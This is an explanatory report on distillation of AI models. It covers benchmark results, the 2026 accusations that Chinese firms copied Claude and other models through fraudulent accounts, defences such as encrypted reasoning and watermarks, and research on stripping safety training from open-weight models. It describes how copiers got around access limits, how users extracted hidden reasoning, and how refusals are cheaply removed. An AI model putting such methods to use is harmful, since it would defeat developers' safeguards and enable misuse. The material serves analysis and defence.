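DeepSeek fine-tuned its distilled models on the same 800,000 examples, so their scores show how much a student model's size matters. MATH-500 is the easiest of the four tests. GPQA Diamond has hard multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that does not reason at length, is included for comparison.

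| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
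| GPT-4o | Not published | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student, which fits on a phone, beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests. It scored far below GPT-4o on programming and science, and its 33.8% on GPQA is not much above the 25% expected from guessing. Mathematics contests mostly test method, but GPQA also requires knowledge, and a model with 1.5 billion weights can store little of it.

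R1 is much larger than its 32-billion-weight student, but it uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token, so the student does nearly as much arithmetic per token.

Scores depended on more than the starting model's size. The Llama model with 70 billion weights scored lower on AIME than the Qwen model with 32 billion, though both were trained on the same examples.

The distilled 32-billion-weight Qwen scored higher on AIME than the one DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, and it led by 7 points on GPQA and 17 on LiveCodeBench. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that reinforcement learning from scratch failed on two of the company's early models, with 7 and 16 billion weights. Both models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A specialized mathematics model with 7 billion weights did improve, but its 22.3% on AIME was well under half the score of the distilled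 model of the same size.

### How much computing it saves

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power a model would have needed in pre-training to reach scores like these without a teacher. The estimate was several times the actual amount for GPQA and several orders of magnitude more for MATH. Because the two estimates differ so much, neither is good evidence of a model's general ability.

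Epoch AI concludes that broader evidence "weakly" suggests distillation gives a severalfold saving. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving there. OpenAI's mini models respond so quickly that they probably have several times fewer weights than the originals, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons.

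Epoch AI describes several limits to distillation. Smaller student models retain less of the teacher's ability, and it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth. Distilled models may be tuned to well-known tests and do worse on other tasks. Leading companies can also restrict distillation by keeping their strongest models private or offering them only to chosen customers. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning as well.

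DeepSeek's paper describes only supervised fine-tuning of the distilled R1 models on sampled text, although a footnote in Epoch AI's essay says they learned from the teacher's full probabilities. The distilled models' scores are therefore a better guide to what a rival could do from outside, since a rival gets only text. But DeepSeek's students saw R1's complete reasoning, which most closed models hide.

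### How much text it takes

DeepSeek's 804,745 fine-tuning examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. That is 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained R1's base model. Producing the examples took about 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. At a hypothetical API price of $10 per million tokens, an outsider would pay $43,000 for that many tokens.

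Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese companies in February 2026 included counts of their exchanges with Claude. For MiniMax, Epoch AI multiplied 10 million exchanges by a guess of 10,000 tokens each to get 100 billion tokens, 23 times the R1 set. Anthropic's count was over 13 million, so the same total would mean about 7,700 tokens per exchange. At that length, the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would hold about 1.2 billion tokens. At 10,000 tokens each, they would hold 1.5 billion, roughly a third of the R1 set.

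Interconnects calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a leading model, noting that Olmo 3's fine-tuning set alone held 20 billion tokens. Still, DeepSeek's exchanges are 150 times as many as the examples the s1 team used. They could teach a model one narrow skill quite well, but would barely change the general ability of a very large one. Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. All these totals are uncertain, because an exchange may include a long prompt that the teacher did not write.

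Quantity is also a poor guide because some teachers unexpectedly make their students worse. Lambert writes in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that the best model is often not the best teacher. OpenThoughts and Olmo, the leading fully open projects, have struggled to switch their recipes to the strongest models, and the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising one. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) similarly cites research finding that small students learn better from short solutions, and that even a little long material can make them much worse. A developer cut off from the strongest closed model may therefore lose less than one would expect.

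### When the developer hides the reasoning

Since o1, closed developers have usually hidden their models' chains of thought and returned at most a summary. Lambert thinks it would be very hard to train on answers without the reasoning. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the performance of a student trained with the full reasoning as a soft upper bound for one trained without it.

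*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, November 2026) measured how much ability still transfers when students don't see the teacher's reasoning. The students were two Qwen3 models that could already reason but did poorly on long tasks. One set of experiments used tasks from AppWorld, a test in which a model operates everyday applications on a user's behalf. The teachers were Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed one. Each teacher made 270 attempts at a set of training tasks, and the students learned from the recordings. Some students saw only the teacher's actions, some also saw a sentence or two summarizing the reasoning behind each action, and some saw the full reasoning, which was available only from Qwen3.6-27B. The table gives the share of new tasks that each student completed.

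| Student | Teacher | Before training | Actions only | Actions and summaries | Full reasoning | Teacher's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | Open | 7.3% | 17.9% | 34.5% | 29.2% | 60.7% |
| 32 billion weights | Open | 11.5% | 25.4% | 29.8% | 27.8% | 60.7% |
| 4 billion weights | Closed | 7.3% | 35.1% | 48.2% | Hidden | 89.3% |
| 32 billion weights | Closed | 11.5% | 44.4% | 59.1% | Hidden | 89.3% |

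Hiding the closed model's reasoning did not protect its skill very well. Student models trained only on its actions did better than those trained with the weaker open teacher's full reasoning. Summaries worked about as well as full reasoning, and the small differences between them could be due to chance.

The smaller student trained on full reasoning also copied the teacher's style, as the imitations of 2023 had. It began 85% of its early thoughts with "The user", much as the teacher did, and ran out of its token allowance on a fifth of the tasks. The students that never saw the full reasoning kept their own way of thinking and mainly learned what to do.

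This is compatible with Lambert's point about the data that gives a model its first reasoning habits, because Kopiczko and colleagues started from models that already had them. Anyone can download such models, so hiding a chain of thought gives less protection against copying in 2026 than it did when o1 came out and there was no open reasoning model to start from.

The students still fell far short of their teachers, and the gap was widest on real programming problems, where GPT-5.6 Luna solved 88.2% and its students solved 27.8% and 35.2%, in a single run each. On long tasks, a small difference in the success rate per turn can produce a large difference in the final score. If every turn of an AppWorld task had to succeed independently, the closed teacher's 89.3% over about 17 turns would imply a success rate of 99.3% per turn, and the smaller student's 48.2% over about 20 turns would imply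 96.4%.

### Why imitation stops at the teacher

The text-only loss is lowest when the student gives each token the same probability as the teacher would. If a teacher solves 60% of a set of problems, a student trained perfectly on its unfiltered answers will therefore also solve 60%, and will make the same kinds of mistake. Training for longer cannot raise that score, because the loss penalizes any departure from the teacher, even an improvement.

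Developers can raise this ceiling by throwing away the teacher's wrong answers. A teacher that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁶) of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. A student trained only on the correct attempts may then solve such problems more reliably than the teacher. Combining several teachers can help in the same way. But if no teacher ever solves a problem, there are no correct attempts to train on.

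Interconnects describes a case in which a student model did get ahead. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet outperformed the larger Opus for a time, and the post attributes much of this to distillation from internal versions of Opus. According to the post, such reversals will probably be rare and depend heavily on the timing of releases.

Imitation also leaves the student unprepared for its own mistakes, because the teacher's answers show how to recover from different ones. Reinforcement learning works on the student's own attempts, so it corrects the errors the student makes, and it can reward a solution that no teacher has found. Those attempts have to come from the model in training, so a developer cannot buy them through someone else's API, and generating them takes most of the computing that reinforcement learning uses.

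Researchers disagree about how much of a finished model's ability comes from distillation and how much from reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled text only gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. The post notes that R1-Zero succeeded without that starting point, and it describes teacher models as mostly a cheap substitute for the human experts whom American companies pay to write out solutions. The researcher has a stake in this, since Zyphra also distils. But Skywork's model fits the argument, having gained seven points on AIME when reinforcement learning followed distillation, and DeepSeek concluded that further progress may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

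Lambert similarly thinks distillation helps most when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where a first set of good answers gives reinforcement learning something to build on. Distillation's share of final performance has fallen as developers have scaled up reinforcement learning. Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation can speed up or replace some steps in making a model but cannot copy an entire model, and that public information is not enough to determine how much it contributes.

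Epoch AI's several-fold saving and the Zyphra researcher's scepticism can be reconciled because they address different questions. Epoch AI mostly estimated how much a student saves in reaching a score that a teacher has already reached. The sceptics are asking how much sooner a company finishes its next flagship model because it copied another, and nobody outside the companies has measured that. Timing also limits what a company can gain, because it can only copy a model that it can already use. Lambert reckons that Claude Fable 5 appeared too late to have helped train Moonshot's Kimi K3, though it could still help train later models.

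## The 2026 accusations of mass copying and the defences against it

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders were using their models' answers on a large scale to train competing models, which breaks the companies' terms of service. The evidence came mostly from the companies' own account records, which outsiders cannot inspect.

### What the companies reported

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed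 the copying requests with those of other customers.

A single request for help with data analysis looks the same whether it comes from a student or from someone copying the model, so Anthropic looked for patterns across many requests. It saw coordinated accounts send near-identical prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It linked accounts to particular firms through IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same users. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

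DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a scoring guide, which is the job of the AI judge in reinforcement learning. Other requests were for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to train a model to steer conversations away from such subjects.

OpenAI made its accusation to a committee of the House of Representatives. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically and had found ways around its access restrictions. It also reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people with suspected links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Google cited a smaller case, an attack of 100,000 queries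 to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers cases from the previous eight months. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, about nine times the February total for all three firms. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

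Anthropic has a commercial and a political interest in these accusations. It has long supported American controls on chip exports to China. In February it argued that Chinese developers' rapid progress had wrongly made the controls look ineffective, because that progress depended "in significant part" on American models.

### The September advisory

The US government made a broader accusation on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI). They write that these firms have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and call distillation the "critical core" of the firms' development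 work.

The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly copied from "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1, and nine skills it allegedly sought, from legal work to creative writing. They don't explain how they know this. The models' release dates raise a problem with the claim.

| Date | American models on the agencies' list | DeepSeek's releases |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
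| May 2024 | GPT-4o | |
| 26 December 2024 | | V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | | R1 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| 24 March 2025 | | V3, updated |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | |
| 28 May 2025 | | R1, updated |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2, experimental version |
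| 1 December 2025 | | V3.2 |

Of the ten American models in the table, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available when DeepSeek trained the original V3 and R1. The agencies also list "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not OpenAI's names. They may mean GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or the small versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, so DeepSeek could have used at most one of the two for the original V3 and R1.

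GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 did, but the agencies do not list it, and OpenAI hid its chain of thought. The listed models therefore cannot explain how the original R1, which caused the alarm in January 2025, learned to reason.

The agencies could still be right in a narrower sense. DeepSeek may have trained the original V3 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, or the agencies may be using "V3" and "R1" as names for whole families of models. Claude 3.7 and the two Gemini previews came out early enough to help train the updated R1 of May 2025. Claude 3.7 would have been an especially useful teacher model because Anthropic let customers see its full chain of thought. DeepSeek could have used the remaining models for later versions of V3. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, after the period the agencies give, so either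 the list or the period is wrong.

The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. The agencies say the company improved its M2 model with data from several sources, including Gemini 3 Pro. But MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, and Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro until November. MiniMax followed M2 with M2.1 in December. Loose naming would explain both entries and seems more likely than invented evidence.

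The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, although Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for that. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic reported that one of its distillation cases had involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. That makes it more likely that somebody copied Fable 5, but does not show which model was trained on the data. Moonshot's list also includes GPT-oss-20b, which is not evidence of wrongdoing because OpenAI released that model's weights under a licence that allows others to train on its answers.

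### How much of the work was copying

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the firms' work. But scale alone does not show how much copying contributed to a model. Billions of tokens could fill a large fine-tuning set, yet they are a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pre-training. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of copied data. DeepSeek had stated in its report that the figure covered only the final run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

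Toner, who testified to the Senate in April, accepted that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese firms but thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. She pointed to the inventiveness of Chinese researchers and to other kinds of theft. In January, a jury had convicted a Google employee of stealing confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories.

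The agencies' claim is more plausible for 2026 than for the original R1. If Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges averaged only 1,000 tokens each, they would total 151 billion tokens, more than seven times Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. A company with that much text from a stronger model could build much of its later training around it.

### The replies

The Chinese government replied on 9 September. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance" and urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Mao had not read the specific reports, according to *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

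The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, reported in the same newspaper in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). It called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It also promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The American agencies had already agreed that distillation is a legitimate technique. They had complained about disguised access and broken terms of use, which the ministry did not address.

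DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge. In exchanges with reviewers that *Nature* published alongside the R1 paper in September 2025, its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, and that AI-written text had reached its base model through ordinary web pages. The denial does not cover other companies' models or anything DeepSeek trained later. But it is believable, because several teams that openly replicated the work got similar gains from reinforcement learning alone.

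Critics also objected that the accusers had done much the same thing. American developers trained their models on books and websites without asking the people who wrote them, and many are now defending copyright suits. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, one of the models the agencies say Chinese firms copied, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security answers that copyright holders can sue an American company in American courts, whereas the alleged copiers used fraudulent accounts and work in a country whose commercial technology can reach its military. These differences give the US government a reason to act, but they will not persuade other governments that the companies have been wronged, and they don't help a novelist whose books trained Claude.

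### Defences and what they cost honest users

Hiding a model's reasoning is the oldest of these defences, and it has become more elaborate. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's program cannot read but sends back with each new message so that Claude can pick up where it left off. Some customers found they could get Claude to reveal the reasoning by altering earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a change that makes the API return an error if anything before a block has been altered. The change applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

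Many legitimate programs also rewrite earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation or to change the tools the model can use. Their developers must either adapt the programs or let the API discard the reasoning, which can make Claude use many more tokens. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for ordinary users to find where an answer went wrong, because they cannot read through it.

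Account checks also affect honest customers. Anthropic tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which copiers had exploited most. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that Anthropic's newer detection system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. But in a hypothetical service with a million accounts, 1,000 of them run by copiers, a detector that caught 90% of the copiers and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 copiers and about 1,000 honest customers. Anthropic responds to suspected copying by lowering usage limits and banning accounts. It also charges for some malicious requests that return nothing usable, and a customer flagged by mistake could be charged for these.

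The American agencies also recommend that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers, so that the copied text makes worse training data. Researchers have tested a version that changes only the few sentences in a chain of thought that matter most to the conclusion. Copiers can check the quality of what they collect, and the agencies say the Chinese firms already do. An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying may have no reason to check, and could act on a bad answer. A ban does such a customer less harm, because they know about it and can appeal.

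A watermark can help to prove copying, though it does not prevent it. Before the model generates each token, a program secretly divides the vocabulary into two halves and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. A student trained on the text picks up some of this bias. Suppose 5,200 of 10,000 tokens from the student come from the favoured halves, when chance would give about 5,000. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50, so the result is four standard deviations above chance, which happens by luck about once in 30,000 tries. Researchers at Meta reported in 2024 that they could detect such traces with high confidence even when only 5% of a student's training text carried the watermark.

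The watermark slightly changes the wording of every customer's answers, and rewriting the text weakens it. It also cannot show how the text reached the student model. A developer could reply, as DeepSeek did about the text in V3's training data, that it came from ordinary web pages. A strong signal would make that explanation harder to believe, especially if each account's answers carried a different watermark.

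Copiers spread their requests over several companies, so each company sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and the agencies want more of this sharing. It reduces customers' privacy, since information about how they use one service can reach its competitors and the government. A customer banned by mistake at one company could also be banned at others.

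In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that the new methods had cut the amount of data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Anthropic can count only the copying it recognizes, so the true reduction may be smaller. According to Zhou, Anthropic also warned that copiers would move to less protected services unless other companies adopted similar defences.

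The remaining few per cent could still be useful to a copier. If a campaign of 151 million exchanges shrank by 90%, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as Anthropic counted for all three firms in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, ten times DeepSeek's alleged total. Copying a narrow skill takes far fewer exchanges than that.

### Washington's response

In a memorandum published by the White House on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the memorandum came shortly before President Trump's planned visit to Beijing. The administration promised to tell American companies about attempted copying and help them coordinate their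 defences. It was also exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Lawfare did not expect the plan to frighten China's laboratories.

Members of Congress have introduced several bills, with different aims:

- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is meant to keep foreign companies from acquiring American models' abilities. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November.
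- A bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the standards institute, write guidance on countering distillation, as CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reported.
- The China FIREWALL Act, also from October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or software built on them, with a few exceptions.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese developers, and any model substantially derived from them, including by distillation.

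The defence bill is the most likely to become law, since Congress passes one every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved another. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that leaders had agreed to add chip export controls and might release the final text within days. It was not yet clear whether that text would include section 1651.

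The government could also put the firms on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would require American companies to get a licence before exporting to them. Zhou writes that it had not done so over distillation by October, and Hansen was still calling for it a month later. Zhipu, one of the six firms the agencies accused in 2026, has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. Just Security proposes listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax first, then sanctioning the individuals and resellers involved, and cutting the firms off from the American financial system only if the copying continues. It concedes that listed companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks and that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry needs.

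Prosecutors would have a harder time. Copying through an API breaks a contract, but courts have not decided whether a model's answers can be trade secrets when the company sells them to anyone. Charges of using false credentials to get around access restrictions may fit better, though an indictment would have little effect on someone who stays in China.

### What no defence can recall

These measures can only limit future copying. A copier whose account is banned still has the answers it already collected, and once a developer has trained a model on those answers, deleting the answers would not undo the training. A procurement ban can keep a model like Kimi K3 out of American government offices, but everyone else can still download it.

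Encrypted reasoning is a partial exception. A copier may have saved thousands of conversations containing encrypted blocks it cannot read, hoping to extract the reasoning later through Claude. On several of its newer models, Anthropic now lets only the account that created a block, or an account linked to it, use the block again. If Anthropic bans that account, the copier keeps the files but can no longer use it to read them. This works only because Anthropic kept the key, and it doesn't protect reasoning the copier has already decoded.

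Copied answers lose value as better models appear, which is presumably why MiniMax switched to Anthropic's new model within a day. A defence that holds for six months could therefore leave a copier with plenty of old data but little from the models it most wants to match. The copier's own models would still retain what they had learned from the old data, and it could use them to produce more data.

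## Removing safety training from models that anyone can download

Anthropic can ban an account or reject an encrypted block because customers reach Claude only through a service. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses that control over every copy that others run, leaving only the safeguards trained into the weights. Research published since 2023 has repeatedly shown that anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo that safety training.

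### How altered copies spread

Repeating the first experiments took some skill, but by late 2025 free software had automated most of the process, and people could alter a model without understanding how it works inside. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs counted the altered models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training, and 8,164 compressed copies of them. Not counting the copies, people posted about 89 such models a month before the software appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of people making them rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

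An altered version of a popular model probably appears within days or weeks of its release, rather than months. 10a Labs did not measure this delay, but one account covered 72 model families in 79 days, nearly one a day.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), collected 17,104 models related to "uncensorship" from the same site. The 10a Labs search found a similar number, 17,727 entries, but the firm removed about 30% as false hits, which the earlier study's count probably also includes. Both studies counted listings, and several listings can hold the same model. 10a Labs also used a language model to sort its entries, with no human check, and left out private collections and other sites.

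Most of these models are small. About 41% of the entries have 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. The firm also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use altered models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots.

Nobody can withdraw the findings or the copies. The papers have been public for years, and researchers need them to test new defences. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions. One of them, which had posted 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models still circulate elsewhere.

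Publishing the findings helped defenders less than publishing a software flaw usually does, because a developer can strengthen its next model but not the copies people have already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

### Models with little to remove

In July 2026 AISI wrote that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, such as strong hacking skills, creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because the developer permanently gives up the means to detect and stop it.

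Safeguards barely hindered AISI's own hacking tests of two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but the refusals did not persist. Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

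The non-profit SaferAI got a similar result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. For these subjects at least, some of the strongest open models of mid-2026 had little safety training to remove.

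### Why trained refusal comes off

A model gains most of its knowledge in pre-training, and the safety training that follows mainly changes how it responds to certain requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes the result as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Someone who removes the refusals therefore does not have to teach the model biology or programming again.

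Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safety training harder to remove. Some simulate an attack repeatedly during training and adjust the weights so that the attack achieves little. Others try to make a model unlearn a subject, for example by scrambling its internal processing of dangerous text. Teams often report that their defences withstand further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outsiders' tests of such claims and found that the best defences lasted several hundred training steps.

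One reason for the difference is that developers tend to train a model against a narrow range of attacks, and outsiders try others. Defences that last longer also tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that defences are hard to compare because studies choose different attacks and measure success differently, and it offers a common set of tests. Even a defence that survived thousands of steps might delay an attacker only briefly, since Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

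### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of pre-training, so that there is no hidden ability to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, aiming for them to know as little as possible about a set of biology topics related to biological weapons. The topics served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

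Their filter had two stages. A program first checked every document against a list of suspicious terms and passed the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. For most of the training data, the team skipped the classifier and discarded all the flagged documents, 8.42% of the total, because it preferred losing some useful biology to letting dangerous material through.

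The team had trouble measuring what the models didn't know. It used a public multiple-choice test with four options per question, and found that always choosing the longest option scored 46%. It therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

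The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as defences added after pre-training could. Further training on unrelated text did not affect the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid one of those later defences. Many businesses adapt open models to their own documents, so they could weaken a safeguard by accident.

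Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is a more durable safeguard than training the model to refuse, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, and that anyone who can run 100 could run thousands more. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training material. The research dataset they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. They did not test how much material an attacker would need.

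### Where filtering fails

A model whose training data was filtered to remove dangerous information can still use that information if someone includes it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Combining the filter with a defence that scrambles the processing of dangerous text prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker also trained the model further.

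This weakness matters less when people could easily find the information without the model, and more when the model is good at understanding difficult papers and connecting them. The same property can be useful in a closed model, because the developer could keep a sensitive library separate from the model and give only trusted customers access to it. With open weights, any user can supply the library.

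Filtering training data works much better on facts than on attitudes. Other researchers removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts, found in relatively few documents, to help with a technical subject, but can be rude or agree to a harmful request without having seen any particular document. The team also tried teaching its models false biology, which should have made them even less useful to an attacker, but this had no clear benefit and often raised their test scores.

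The results may also not hold for larger models. The models in the experiment had about a four-hundredth as many weights as Kimi K3.1 Pro and trained on a tenth as many tokens as Olmo 3. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested filtering that removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, and found that it became more effective as models grew to about 7 billion weights. The paper warns that this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through.

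The evidence from larger models is less encouraging. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it prepared gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut, and found that the cut made no substantial difference to gpt-oss's biology scores. But halving a dataset is much weaker than removing a subject. If a fact appears in ten documents and the developer removes each with a probability of one half, the chance that all ten are removed is about one in a thousand.

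Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by cutting hacking material from its training. Constantin reported that on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, so the cuts presumably affected only those later stages and left everything K3 had learned in pre-training. The test did not measure how much the score would rise if someone trained the released model on the missing material.

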